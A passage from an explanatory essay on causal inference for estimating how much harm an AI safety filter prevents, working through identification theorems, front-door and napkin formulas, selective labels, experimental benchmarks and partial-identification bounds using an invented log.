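All of these methods become unreliable when comparable unscreened requests are rare, because the estimate then depends heavily on the outcomes of a few requests with very large weights. According to *Using Balancing Weights to Target the Treatment Effect on the Treated* (2022), weights chosen to make the groups' characteristics match may give a usable estimate of the ETT in some cases where ordinary weights fail, but beyond a certain point neither kind works. Some analysts then estimate the average effect only in the part of the population where the groups overlap. For a filter, that would leave out the requests that are almost always screened, which are probably the most dangerous.

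Several sets of variables may satisfy the premises, and the choice among them affects precision. The diagram alone determines the most precise set for the average effect on everyone, but Okubo proves that no such rule exists for the ETT. Adding a variable that predicts harm without the filter can even make the ETT estimate less precise when treatment is uncommon, as screening is in the invented log. In a scan of 49 randomly generated structures, the best sets for the two effects differed in 10, and using the wrong one raised the variance by between 2.9% and 25.9%. The differences were smaller in real data from a job-training programme, with 185 trainees and 15,992 comparison workers. Where dropping a single variable left the estimate essentially unchanged, it reduced the standard error by at most 1.6%. Okubo concludes that analysts should choose variables for validity before precision, and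 this seems right for filters too, since a missing confounder removed 590 of the invented company's 800 prevented responses from the estimate.

### A test for any diagram

Adjustment is only one way of getting the ETT from a log. Shpitser and Pearl's first theorem covers every diagram with a single treatment.

The ETT is difficult because it combines two situations, the filter being on and the filter being off, and one screening variable can't be both at once. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe three layers of causal questions, known as seeing, doing and imagining. How often screened requests lead to harm is a question about seeing. How often requests would lead to harm if the company switched the filter off for everyone is a question about doing. The ETT belongs to the third layer, imagining, because it concerns what would have happened with the filter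 off to requests that had it on.

Theorem 1 solves this by adding a copy. The analyst draws a new variable, W, with the same parents as X, including the hidden ones, and no children. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and its children are those it has arrows to. The log identifies P(Y_x = y | x′) exactly when, in the enlarged diagram, it identifies

P(y | w, do(x))

Here do(x) means setting X to x regardless of its usual causes. Replacing w with x′ in the formula for this expression gives the formula for the ETT.

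For a filter, W is naturally read as the router's decision, and X as the switch that the decision normally controls. Suppose an engineer jams the switch off while the router keeps recording its decisions. Then P(y | W = 1, do(X = 0)) is the harm rate among the requests that the router selected for screening.

When trust is the only confounder, it has arrows to W, X and Y. Jamming the switch removes the arrow from trust to X. The router's decision is then related to harm only through trust, and holding trust fixed blocks that path. The harm rate for a given decision w is therefore Σ_t P(y | t, X = 0) P(t | w), where t is the trust tier. Setting w to 1 gives the adjustment formula. If the diagram also includes hidden intent, the decision is related to intent as well, which the analyst cannot hold fixed.

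The copy also shows that an ideal experiment could check the adjustment's assumption, which is that screening is unrelated to the unfiltered outcome within a trust tier. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) separates such assumptions from those that could be checked only by seeing one unit under two conflicting treatments. An experimenter could record the router's decision, force the filter off and see whether the decision still predicts harm within a tier. A log can't provide this check if nobody ever overrode the router.

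Theorem 2 gives a test that needs no copy:

1. Keep only harm and the variables that influence it, directly or through others.
2. Draw every hidden shared cause as a two-headed arrow.
3. Look for a path made up entirely of two-headed arrows that leads from screening to one of its children.

If there is such a path, the diagram and the log don't identify the ETT. If there isn't, they do. A path like this means that hidden causes of screening are tied to a variable on which the filter acts directly, so the log can't separate their influence from the filter's. (Several filters in a row need a more complicated test.)

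| Diagram | Two-headed path from screening to a child | ETT from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, which the log records, influences screening and harm | None | Yes, by adjustment |
| Hidden intent influences screening and harm, and screening has an arrow straight to harm | Screening ↔ harm | No |
| Hidden intent influences screening and harm, but screening acts only through the delivered response | None | Yes, by the front-door formula |
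| The same, but hidden intent also influences the delivered response | Screening ↔ response | No |

Under the second diagram, different amounts of prevented harm are consistent with the same log, so the amount is not identified. In the invented example, 800 of the 1,200 blocked requests would have led to harmful responses. If only 210 would have, and everything else were the same, the company would still have exactly the same log, with 200 harmful responses among the screened requests and 900 among the rest. Collecting more data of the same kind would never help the company tell which case it was in. The adjusted estimate of 210 would be correct in the second case but far too low in the first.

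When the test succeeds, Theorem 2 also gives the formula for the missing rate. The analyst writes the probability of everything in the log as a product, with one factor for each variable given those that come before it. The analyst then sets X = 1 (filter on) in the factor for screening and in the factors for any variables that two-headed arrows connect to screening, and X = 0 (filter off) in all the others. Dividing by P(X = 1) and summing over the remaining variables gives the missing rate. In the first diagram, the product is P(t) P(X = 1 | t) P(y | t, X = 0). Dividing by P(X = 1) turns the first two factors into P(t | X = 1), so the result is again the adjustment formula.

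### The front-door formula, and why it fails for a working filter

The third diagram in the table is the surprising one, because hidden intent influences both screening and harm and yet the log identifies the ETT. Write m for the delivered response. A two-headed arrow connects screening and harm, so their factors have the filter on, and the factor for the response has it off. The product is P(X = 1) P(m | X = 0) P(y | m, X = 1). After dividing by P(X = 1) and summing over responses, we get the *front-door* formula:

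P(Y0 = y | X = 1) = Σ_m P(y | m, X = 1) P(m | X = 0)

The unscreened requests show the mix of responses the model gives with the filter off. The screened requests show how often each kind of response leads to harm when it goes to the people whose requests the company screens. Combining the two gives the harm those people would have done with unfiltered responses.

*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) lists four conditions for this approach. Applied to a filter, they are:

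- The filter affects harm only through the delivered response.
- Screening and the response have no hidden shared cause.
- Among screened requests, the response and harm have no hidden shared cause.
- Every kind of response that the formula uses occurs among both screened and unscreened requests.

A filter that works violates the last condition. To learn what screened users would do with harmful responses, the analyst has to observe some of them receiving harmful responses, which the filter is meant to prevent. If the filter lets none through, P(y | m, X = 1) is zero divided by zero for harmful responses. In the invented log, 200 harmful responses got through, so the analyst can estimate this probability, but a better filter would leave fewer cases to estimate it from.

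The second and third conditions are no more realistic. Suppose the outcome is downstream harm and the company can trace it, which is unlikely. In the earlier case, 1,000 people would have received harmful responses without the filter, and five of them would have caused serious damage. Four of those five got past the filter. Among screened users who received a harmful response, 4 of 200, or 2%, caused damage. Unscreened requests led to harmful responses 0.10% of the time. If harmless responses never lead to damage, the front-door formula gives 0.10% × 2% × 100,000 = 2 cases of damage without the filter. There were four cases with the filter on, so the filter appears to have caused two when it actually prevented one.

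Both percentages in that product are wrong for this purpose. Without the filter, 1.0% of the screened requests would have led to harmful responses, not 0.10%, because intent shapes what people ask for and so what they get. Only 0.5% of those responses would have led to damage. The 2% figure is too high because skilled, careful users are overrepresented among those who get past a filter. The correct product is 1.0% × 0.5% × 100,000 = 5.

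The formula helps even less with the main outcome, harmful responses. The grader judges harm from the response alone, so P(y | m, X = 1) is always 1 or 0, and the sum is just the share of unscreened requests that got harmful responses. This is the same 0.10% as in the simple comparison, so the formula does not remove the confounding by hidden intent.

An analyst who gets around the missing responses by using a coarser intermediate variable, whether the filter blocked the request, will underestimate the harm prevented. With the filter off, every request passes, so the formula estimates the harm rate without the filter from the 98,800 screened requests that passed. That rate is 200/98,800, or 0.202%, which implies that the filter prevented only about two harmful responses per 100,000 requests. This calculation assumes the blocked requests were like the passed ones, but a classifier selected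 them because they looked harmful, and two-thirds of them would have led to harmful responses.

Guo and colleagues extend the front-door formula for the treated to cases with logged confounders, and use front-door methods to estimate how mobile stroke units affect patients. They also describe a partial check on the assumptions, using a variable that is associated with treatment but doesn't directly influence the outcome. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) describes front-door applications as rare in empirical research and virtually absent from the social sciences, because the conditions are so hard to meet.

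### When the log gives the average effect but not the ETT

A log can identify the filter's average effect on all traffic without identifying the effect on the screened part. Shpitser and Pearl give a diagram where this happens.

A second invented company flags accounts for payment trouble or suspicious behaviour. The flag influences whether a request enters a strict or a light queue. The queue and unlogged alerts about payment trouble both influence whether the filter is in force. Hidden intent influences harm, and it influences screening only through suspicious behaviour. In the diagram, arrows run from flag to queue to screening to harm. A two-headed arrow connects the flag and screening because payment trouble influences both, and another connects the flag and harm because intent influences both.

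Adjustment doesn't work here. If the analyst holds nothing fixed, intent is connected to screening through the flag and the queue. Holding either one fixed opens the collider path, which makes payment trouble and intent related among accounts with the same flag. The front-door formula doesn't work either, because the logs don't record the intermediate variable it needs.

The average effect is identified all the same. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Inference with the Napkin Graph*, study this structure, which gets its name from a diagram that would fit on a napkin, and explain the solution as a ratio. Among accounts with the same flag, the queue has nothing to do with intent or payment trouble. The analyst can therefore use the log to calculate what would happen if *every* request went to the strict queue. In that situation the flag would no longer influence screening. Only payment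 trouble would, and it is unrelated to intent, so the requests left unscreened would be a fair sample of all requests. Their harm rate is the unfiltered rate for all traffic:

P(Y0 = 1) = Σ_s P(Y = 1, X = 0 | z, s) P(s) / Σ_s P(X = 0 | z, s) P(s)

Here, s is the flag and z is the queue. The table scales the log's rates to a million requests, as if all of them had gone to one queue.

| Second invented company | Requests | Left unscreened | Harmful responses among those |
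|---|---|---|---|
| Strict queue, unflagged accounts | 810,000 | 405,000 | 405 |
| Strict queue, flagged accounts | 190,000 | 55,000 | 929 |
| Light queue, unflagged accounts | 810,000 | 729,000 | 729 |
| Light queue, flagged accounts | 190,000 | 131,000 | 1,765 |

The strict queue gives (405 + 929)/(405,000 + 55,000) = 0.29%. The light queue gives (729 + 1,765)/(729,000 + 131,000), which is also 0.29%. The diagram implies that both queues must give the same answer, so a mismatch would have shown that the diagram was wrong.

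Real companies may well fail that check or, worse, pass it by accident. The argument holds only if payment trouble is unrelated to intent, but people who plan to misuse a model have reasons to pay with stolen cards. If the two are related, a two-headed arrow connects screening directly to harm, and the log no longer identifies even the average effect.

By Theorem 2, the ETT is not identified in the original diagram, because a path of two-headed arrows runs from screening to the flag to harm, and harm is a child of screening. The copy in Theorem 1 helps explain why. The ratio sets aside how requests normally come to be screened, but the ETT is about the requests that the router normally screens. The router's decision is evidence about the flag, and so about intent. Payment trouble and intent also become related among requests that received the same decision.

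For an on/off filter, though, the log can identify the ETT even when the diagram fails Theorem 2, because the two-valued identity turns the average unfiltered rate into the rate for the screened requests. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about diagrams, and a diagram doesn't specify how many values a treatment has. Shpitser and Pearl prove that identification fails by constructing two models that agree on the log and disagree on the ETT. The treatment in those models has one value for every combination of a value of X and a value of W, so it has four values even if X and W have only two each. An analyst with an on/off filter whose diagram fails Theorem 2 should therefore still check whether the log identifies the average effect.

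The failure does occur for a filter with several settings, such as off, standard and strict, because the identity then has more than one missing rate. It also affects decisions about changing the settings. Shpitser and Pearl distinguish setting a treatment to a fixed level for everyone from raising it by some amount from its current level. A company does the first when it puts every request on the strict setting, and the second when it tightens each request's current setting by one step. To predict the result of the second, the analyst must make a separate estimate for the requests now at each setting, then average the estimates, weighted by each group's share of traffic. In the napkin diagram, the analyst can predict from the log what would happen if all requests had the strict setting, but not if each moved up a step.

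## How hidden user traits and routing rules break the conditions

In the invented log, adjusting for account trust gave an estimate of 210 prevented harmful responses, but the filter had prevented 800. An estimate can be this far off because the analyst knows too little about why the company screened each request. Logging the reasons would solve that, but the analyst may then find no unscreened requests comparable to the screened ones.

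### Hidden intent

Suppose some users in the invented log want something dangerous, but the log doesn't show who they are. When the filter is off, half of their requests get a harmful response, and none of the other users' requests do.

| Invented running example | Requests | From users with dangerous intent | Harmful responses with the filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust, screened | 80,000 | 1,840 (2.3%) | 920 |
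| Low trust, unscreened | 100,000 | 1,000 (1.0%) | 500 |
| High trust, screened | 20,000 | 160 (0.8%) | 80 |
| High trust, unscreened | 800,000 | 800 (0.1%) | 400 |

Adjusting for trust assumes that dangerous intent is equally common in screened and unscreened low-trust requests. The rate is 1.0% among unscreened requests but 2.3% among screened ones, so the estimate for the screened low-trust group is 400 harmful responses instead of 920. For high-trust requests, the estimate is 10 instead of 80. Together, these errors leave out 590 of the 800 prevented responses.

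Within a tier, the error in the harm rate is the extra share of dangerous intent among screened requests, multiplied by how much that intent raises the chance of harm. For low-trust requests, this is 1.3 points × 50%, or 0.65 points. Both factors are positive if the router finds dangerous requests better than chance, so adjustment usually understates how much harm a filter prevents. The understatement grows as the router gets better at spotting danger from signals that aren't recorded in the log, so improving the router could lower the filter's measured benefit.

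The error goes the other way only if the screened requests are *less* dangerous than unscreened requests that look the same in the log, which can happen when some users are exempt from screening. Suppose another company screens hacking requests from ordinary accounts but exempts security firms it has vetted, and the analyst's log records the topic but not the vetting. The 10,000 screened hacking requests would have led to 300 harmful responses without the filter and led to 60 with it, so the filter prevented 240. The vetted firms sent 5,000 requests, many of them for working exploits, and a grader who sees only the responses marks 1,000 of the responses (20%) as harmful. If the analyst applies that 20% to the screened requests, they estimate 2,000 harmful responses without the filter and therefore 1,940 prevented, about eight times the true number.

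Besides the cyber programme, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes an exemption that gives verified life sciences organisations access to the company's most capable models for internal research. Skilled attackers could have the same effect as exempt customers if they learn to write requests that the router does not flag. The expectation that the bias usually understates the benefit therefore depends on how routers behave, and an analyst should check it against what the company knows about its unscreened traffic.

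Comparisons between language models have the same problem. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) points out that average outcomes in a log don't identify the effect of sending a query to one model instead of another. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it, and then rates its answers highly.

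Jin and Syrgkanis also assume that a hidden user trait can affect the response only through the text the model receives. This is plausible for a single exchange, since the model has no other access to the user. If the assumption holds, two requests with identical full text have the same chance of a harmful response with the filter off, whatever their senders intend. Intent then biases the estimate for the main outcome only through details of the text that the analyst's variables miss.

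Few requests have identical text, and summarizing them by topic or tone can lose the detail that made a request dangerous. The assumption also fails in longer conversations, where users react to the answers they get. When the outcome is downstream harm, even the full text isn't enough, because users' intent also affects what they do with a response.

### Routing inputs that nobody kept

A company can log everything its router reads, but it may not have done so. A log of only what users typed can omit much of that input. For example, Anthropic's checks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also cover memory, files, web search results and content from connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback.

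Routers can also use the model's internal activations, as Cunningham and colleagues' probe does. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at Google, in which a probe is followed by a more compute-intensive language model and two thresholds control how often the second model runs. If the router acts only on the probe's score, the analyst needs only that score and not the activations, which take up a lot of storage.

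The general version of this result is the *balancing score*. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) explains it as a summary of the logged variables that keeps all their information about who gets the treatment. For a router, that could be one number per request, stored with the threshold in force at the time. Recomputing a lost score would require the exact text and the same versions of the model and the probe.

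Human judgement is harder to log. Suppose an employee finds some of an account's conversations worrying and puts the account on a watch list that the router uses. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision makers of this kind, such as judges who know more about a defendant than the data record, and obtains only a range of possible answers. The watch list is easier to deal with if the reviewer's reasons affect screening only through the list, because the company can then log which accounts were on it at the time of each request and doesn't need to know why they were added.

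A company may also delete an input it once had. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) study variables that influenced past decisions but can't be used in future ones for legal or ethical reasons. They show that analysts still need those variables to evaluate a new rule on old data, because the weights have to reflect how the original decisions were made. If the invented company deleted its trust tiers, the analyst would have only the simple comparison, which makes the filter look harmful.

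### A fixed rule leaves nothing to compare

Suppose the router in the invented log gives every request a risk score from 0 to 100. It screens low-trust requests that score at least 40 and high-trust requests that score at least 80, with no exceptions.

| Trust and risk score | Screened | Unscreened | Harmful responses with the filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust, under 40 | 0 | 100,000 | 500 |
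| Low trust, 40–79 | 60,000 | 0 | 480 |
| Low trust, 80 or more | 20,000 | 0 | 440 |
| High trust, under 40 | 0 | 700,000 | 200 |
| High trust, 40–79 | 0 | 100,000 | 200 |
| High trust, 80 or more | 20,000 | 0 | 80 |

The company can't see the last column for the screened rows. An analyst who knows only the trust tier can still calculate the earlier estimate of 410, but does so by comparing high-scoring requests with low-scoring ones.

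An analyst who knows only the score does no better. Of the requests scoring 40 to 79, 60,000 were screened and 100,000 were not, but all the unscreened ones came from high-trust accounts. Applying their harm rate of 0.2% to the screened requests gives 120 harmful responses, when there would have been 480 without the filter. No unscreened requests scored 80 or more, so the analyst has nothing to compare with the 40,000 screened requests in that range.

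Adjusting for both variables removes all the confounding, because the router used nothing else. But every row now has a zero in one of the two columns. Under a fixed rule, two requests that the router treated differently must differ in a variable it used, so they look comparable only if the log omits that variable.

Researchers who evaluate automated decisions from logs call this *deficient support*, meaning that the system had no chance of taking some actions in some situations. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) notes that these logs contain no information about the results of actions the system never chose. If the rule is fixed, only cases near the boundary between two actions help, and cut-off designs rely on those cases. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) warns that a system trained on such logs can perform very badly. *Off-Policy Evaluation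 for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) describes a completely fixed rule as the extreme case and gets around it by using the randomness in what users click. Blocked requests provide no similar randomness, because the user never sees the response.

Real routers may be less rigid than this one, but D'Amour and colleagues show that the problem also appears gradually. Each variable an analyst adds makes it more plausible that no confounder is missing, but also makes treatment easier to predict. Their strict version of overlap requires every unit's chance of treatment to be between η and 1 − η, where η is a small positive number, so no classifier could tell treated from untreated units with an accuracy above 1 − η. The ETT needs only the upper limit, but a good router violates that limit. If requests of some kind have a 99.9% chance of being screened, each unscreened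 one has to stand in for 999 screened ones.

Statistical software will produce an estimate even without overlap, by extending a curve from the unscreened requests to the screened ones. Two curves can match on low-trust requests scoring under 40 and diverge above that. A curve that stays at 0.5% predicts 400 harmful responses among the screened low-trust requests, while one that rises to 1% in the middle band and 2% in the top band predicts 1,000. The true number is 920, but the log contains no evidence for choosing the second curve over the first.

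### When recorded harm depends on screening

So far we have assumed that a perfect grader judges every delivered response. In practice, a company may find out that a response was harmful only if someone reviews it, and people more often review traffic that has already raised suspicion.

This is a case of *selective labels*, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes get recorded. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether defendants reoffend before trial only if a judge releases them. A blocked request resembles a defendant held in jail, since nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. But screening can also affect which *delivered* responses get a label.

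Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that, by default, no staff can read conversations kept under this policy, but human review can follow when an automated system flags one. Suppose the invented company relies on reviewers like these instead of a perfect grader, and they find 90% of the harmful responses in screened traffic but only 10% of those in unscreened traffic. The records then show 180 harmful responses to screened requests, while the unscreened records, adjusted for trust, predict 41 without the filter. The method now estimates that the filter added 139 harmful responses, although with a perfect grader it estimated that the filter prevented 210.

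Deletion can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Under the same policy, Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. For consumer accounts, it can keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven years, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. Suppose the invented company keeps all its screened conversations but, by the time it grades them, has only 9,000 flagged conversations left from the unscreened traffic, with 450 harmful responses among them. If it applied that 5% rate to the 100,000 screened requests, it would estimate that the filter prevented 4,800 harmful responses, six times the true number.

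Statistical corrections may not fix this. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even if no variable is hidden. They propose using cases on which experts decide consistently to help fill in the missing labels. For a filter, that could mean counting every clear-cut block as a harmful response prevented, but 400 of the 1,200 blocks in the invented log prevented nothing.

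*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients whose treatment keeps doctors from learning whether they would have recovered. It evaluates predictions for these patients against experts' guesses, separately from predictions for patients with known outcomes. Experts could assess blocked requests in a similar way, though they would have to guess both what the user wanted and whether the model would have helped.

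The solution is simpler for delivered responses. The company can randomly sample screened and unscreened traffic before it deletes anything, and have the same grader judge both without knowing which is which. The samples have to be large because harm is rare. A sample of 100,000 unscreened requests would yield about 100 harmful responses, which gives a margin of error of roughly 20% either way.

### Adjusting for the wrong variable

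Adjusting for everything in the log to avoid missing a confounder can bias the estimate, because some of those variables will be consequences of screening. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, repeat an old warning against adjusting for anything the treatment could have changed. For example, an analyst might adjust for whether a human reviewed the conversation. If reviewers read every screened conversation but only the unscreened ones that somebody reported, the unscreened conversations they review will be unusually bad. Comparing only reviewed conversations will then make the filter look better than it is.

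Researchers disagree more about variables fixed before screening. The traditional advice is to adjust for all of them, but *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) cautions that adjusting for such a variable can introduce bias if it is a common effect of two hidden causes. *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* (2014) traces the controversy and cites simulations in which this bias is small in many realistic settings. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) adds that the bias may not be small with strong dependencies and non-linear relations.

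Account flags may well fall under that exception, because companies create them by rule. Suppose the earlier company, which flags accounts for payment trouble or suspicious behaviour, screens all accounts with payment trouble and no others. Suppose also that each problem affects 10% of accounts, independently of the other, that every account sends the same number of requests, and that the filter does nothing. Suspicious accounts get harmful responses 1% of the time and others 0.1%. Across all accounts, screened and unscreened requests then both have a harm rate of 0.19%, and the analyst correctly finds no effect.

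Among flagged accounts, however, the unscreened ones have no payment trouble, so they must all be suspicious, and their harm rate is 1%. The screened ones still have a rate of 0.19%, so a filter that prevents no harm appears to prevent 81% of it.

An analyst can make this mistake without adjusting for anything, because restricting a study to certain people has the same effect. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* shows this with the example of a study of preterm birth and childhood diabetes that includes only mothers without diabetes. A company that deletes unflagged conversations and analyses the rest has restricted its study to flagged traffic. If the log contains every input to the router, the safest choice is to adjust for those inputs and not for flags the router doesn't use.

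### How adjustment has compared with experiments

The best evidence on how much these problems matter comes from studies that estimate the same effect twice, once from a randomised experiment and once from ordinary records. None of the major studies is about safety filters, but the largest is about another automated system that chooses whom to treat.

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. In each one, Facebook withheld the campaign's adverts from a randomly chosen group of users. The researchers used this held-out group to calculate the true effect on people who saw the adverts, which is an ETT. They then tried to recover the same effect without the held-out group, by comparing people who saw the adverts with eligible people who happened not to.

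The researchers had over 5,000 facts about each user, including interests, recent activity, and Facebook's prediction of whether the advert would work on that person. They tried matching users on their predicted chance of seeing the advert. They also tried *double machine learning*, a form of doubly robust estimation that uses machine learning for both of its models. The table gives the median *lift*, the percentage by which the adverts raised the number of people taking an action.

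| Action measured | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning came closer to the experiment's estimate than a raw comparison did for about four in five of the 1,673 outcomes. But for about three quarters of them, its estimate still differed from the experiment's by more than chance would explain.

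Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook holds an auction each time it has space for an advert, and whether somebody sees a particular advert depends on facts about that auction that the company doesn't normally keep. A sufficient log would have to include the facts that determined whether the advert entered the auction, won it and appeared on the screen. The researchers doubt that any platform could justify the cost of keeping such a log.

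The errors were smaller for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had probably already dealt with the advertiser. They were also smaller when few people would have acted without the advert, when the experiment was larger, and when a smaller share of eligible users saw the advert. Even in these cases, the average error was still high.

Eckles and Bakshy (2017) also studied Facebook, in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, and had much more success. They measured how much more likely people are to share a link after seeing a friend share it. In the experiment, seeing the friend's share made people 6.8 times as likely to share the link. A raw comparison gave 28.5 times, and adjusting for age and gender barely helped. Also adjusting for how often the person had shared links from the same website lowered the estimate to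 8.9. A model with about 3,700 measures of past behaviour gave 7.4, which removed 97% of the bias.

A filter's analyst could try the equivalent measure, how often an account has received harmful responses on the same subject. But Eckles and Bakshy caution that their result may not extend to rare or new behaviours, and dangerous requests are rare and often come from new accounts. Gordon and colleagues also had records of past behaviour, including earlier purchases, and these weren't enough. One possible reason is that friends don't choose what to share by predicting who will pass it on, whereas an advertising system, which a filter's router more closely resembles, chooses whom to target by predicting who will act.

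### LaLonde's test and its successors

Checking adjustment against experiments goes back to the economist Robert LaLonde's 1986 reanalysis of the National Supported Work programme, which had randomly assigned people with very poor job prospects to training or to a control group. In LaLonde's data, training raised men's yearly earnings by $886. He then replaced the control group with people from national surveys and applied the standard methods of the time. The estimates varied widely and were often large and negative, because the survey groups were much better off. Men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while those in the two main survey groups had earned $14,000 and $19,000.

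In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba argued that better methods could solve the problem. They used the men whose 1974 earnings were also available, for whom the experimental estimate was $1,794. They compared the trainees only with survey members who had a similar predicted chance of being in the programme. Their estimates came close to the experiment's, which they credited to discarding everyone who wasn't comparable.

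Imbens and Xu have since applied ten methods to the same data. When they used one of the two surveys and kept only people with comparable counterparts in the other group, all the estimates were near the experimental result for that sample, $1,911. With the other survey, the estimates were all negative, compared with an experimental result of $306, though the samples were too small to rule out chance. LaLonde's original sample of men also gave mostly negative estimates.

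They then ran a *placebo test*, estimating the effect of the training on earnings in 1975, before it took place. The true effect is zero, and the experimental estimate was close to that. Every method using survey data found a large negative effect, even with good overlap. The trainees therefore differed from the survey members in ways the adjustment missed, and the earlier match with the experiment was partly luck. Imbens and Xu conclude that modern methods reliably estimate the adjusted difference between two groups, but that this difference is the treatment effect only if the adjustment includes every confounder.

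An analyst could run a similar test on traffic from before the filter existed. If the accounts whose requests the company now screens were already getting more harmful responses than others in the same trust tier, the tier doesn't capture all the relevant differences between users.

### What carries over to safety filters

Routers pick requests that are likely to cause harm, so selection hides how much harm the filter prevents. In advertising, selection exaggerates the effect instead, because adverts increase buying and the systems pick people who are already likely to buy. Job training is a closer parallel to filtering. In one data set that Imbens and Xu used, the raw comparison made trainees look $8,497 worse off, when the programme had made them $1,794 better off.

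Gordon and colleagues found smaller errors when few people would have acted anyway, but a filter can't benefit much from this condition. An advert can create purchases that would never have happened, while a filter can only prevent harm that would have happened, so if the unfiltered harm rate is close to zero, the filter has almost nothing to prevent. A large pool of unexposed people also helped in the advertising study. A filter that screens a tenth of traffic leaves a large pool of unscreened requests, but these don't help if none are comparable to the screened ones.

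The biggest difference is what the operator can log. Gordon and colleagues faced billions of auctions a day, run by several systems under different teams. A filter's operator makes a few routing decisions per request using rules it wrote itself, and could easily store the scores, the thresholds, the account's status and the version of the rule. It could therefore collect most of the kinds of data whose absence Gordon and colleagues blame for their errors.

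Gordon and colleagues point out that who sees an advert depends partly on chance, even though the auction follows fixed rules. A user might not visit Facebook that week, the advertiser might have spent its daily budget, or the user might stop scrolling just before the advert. With a complete log, researchers could use these chance events to make fair comparisons. A router, however, normally runs on every request as it arrives, and its decision doesn't depend on anything like scrolling, so even a complete log of a fixed rule's decisions would contain no such chance events.

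## What the log still shows when the effect is not identified: bounds and sensitivity analysis

If an analyst has no comparable unscreened requests, or suspects that the unscreened requests differ from the screened ones in hidden intent, the log can't determine a single value for the ETT, but it still rules out most values. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity *partially identified* if the data are compatible with more than one value of it. Further assumptions can narrow the range of possible values, but the resulting range is only as trustworthy as the assumptions used to get it.

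*Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 1994) uses two party guests to show why even perfect records can leave a range of answers about what would have happened. Bob goes to 90% of the parties Ann attends and misses 90% of those she doesn't. Last night neither came. Two explanations of Bob's behavior fit the same attendance records but give different chances that he would have come had Ann been there. If he misses Ann's parties only because he is ill or busy, the chance is 90%. If he misses them only when he is angry with her, and then does the opposite of whatever she does, the chance is 100%, because he would have come last night if he had been angry.

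### The range without assumptions

The harm rate that the screened requests would have had without the filter must be between 0% and 100%. Their rate with the filter on was 0.20%, so the ETT is between 0.20 − 100 = −99.8 and 0.20 − 0 = +0.2 percentage points. The filter may have prevented up to 99,800 harmful responses or caused up to 200.

The economist Charles Manski brought these worst-case bounds into causal inference in 1990. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, the statistician William Cochran had tried the same idea in 1953 on surveys with missing answers, but gave it up because the results were often too conservative. Without data, the effect could be anything from −100 to +100 points, so the log at least halves the range. But the remaining range always includes zero, so it cannot show whether a filter does any good.

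### Adding assumptions one at a time

The first assumption is that the 98,800 passed requests would have had the same outcomes without the filter. Under this assumption, only the 1,200 blocked requests have unknown unfiltered outcomes, so the filter can't have prevented more than 1,200 harmful responses. This raises the lower end of the range from −99.8 to −1.2.

The company's engineers can check this assumption by confirming that passed requests went to the same model with the same instructions and that nothing edited the responses. The assumption fails when a safeguard quietly changes responses. It also fails for later messages in a conversation after a block has moved that conversation to a weaker model.

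The upper end is still +0.2, because the 200 harmful responses might have gone to blocked requests, perhaps as fragments that reached users before the filter cut in. The next assumption is that blocked requests deliver no harm. A grader can check it by reading whatever those users received. In the invented log they received nothing harmful, so the range is now −1.2 to 0:

−P(blocked | X = 1) ≤ ETT ≤ 0

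Fallback shifts the range without changing its width. If the weaker model gave harmful help on 120 of the 1,200 blocked requests, as in the earlier example, the range would be −1.08 to +0.12.

The range of −1.2 to 0 depends only on the share of questions blocked, so a company that blocked 1,200 harmless questions would get the same range as one that blocked 1,200 dangerous ones.

Collecting more data doesn't narrow the range either. If the analyst treats the log as a sample of future traffic, sampling error widens the range slightly. A method by Guido Imbens and Manski, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes, extends each end by a multiple of its standard error. For a 95% interval, this moves the lower end from −1.20 to about −1.26. A log ten times as long would shrink that margin from 0.06 to about 0.02, but the other 1.2 points would remain. To narrow the range itself, the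 company has to learn something about the blocked requests, for example by replaying them.

A third assumption is that, without the filter, the screened requests would have been at least as harmful as unscreened requests from the same trust tier. Under this assumption, the trust-adjusted estimate of 210 prevented responses becomes a minimum. The assumption is plausible if the router finds dangerous requests better than chance, unless the company exempts vetted customers. Traffic from before the filter existed offers a partial check.

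| Assumption added | Range for the ETT, in points | Harmful responses prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | −99.8 to +0.2 | −200 to 99,800 |
| The filter leaves passed requests alone | −1.2 to +0.2 | −200 to 1,200 |
| Blocked requests deliver no harm | −1.2 to 0 | 0 to 1,200 |
| Screened requests are at least as harmful, unfiltered, as matched unscreened ones | −1.2 to −0.21 | 210 to 1,200 |

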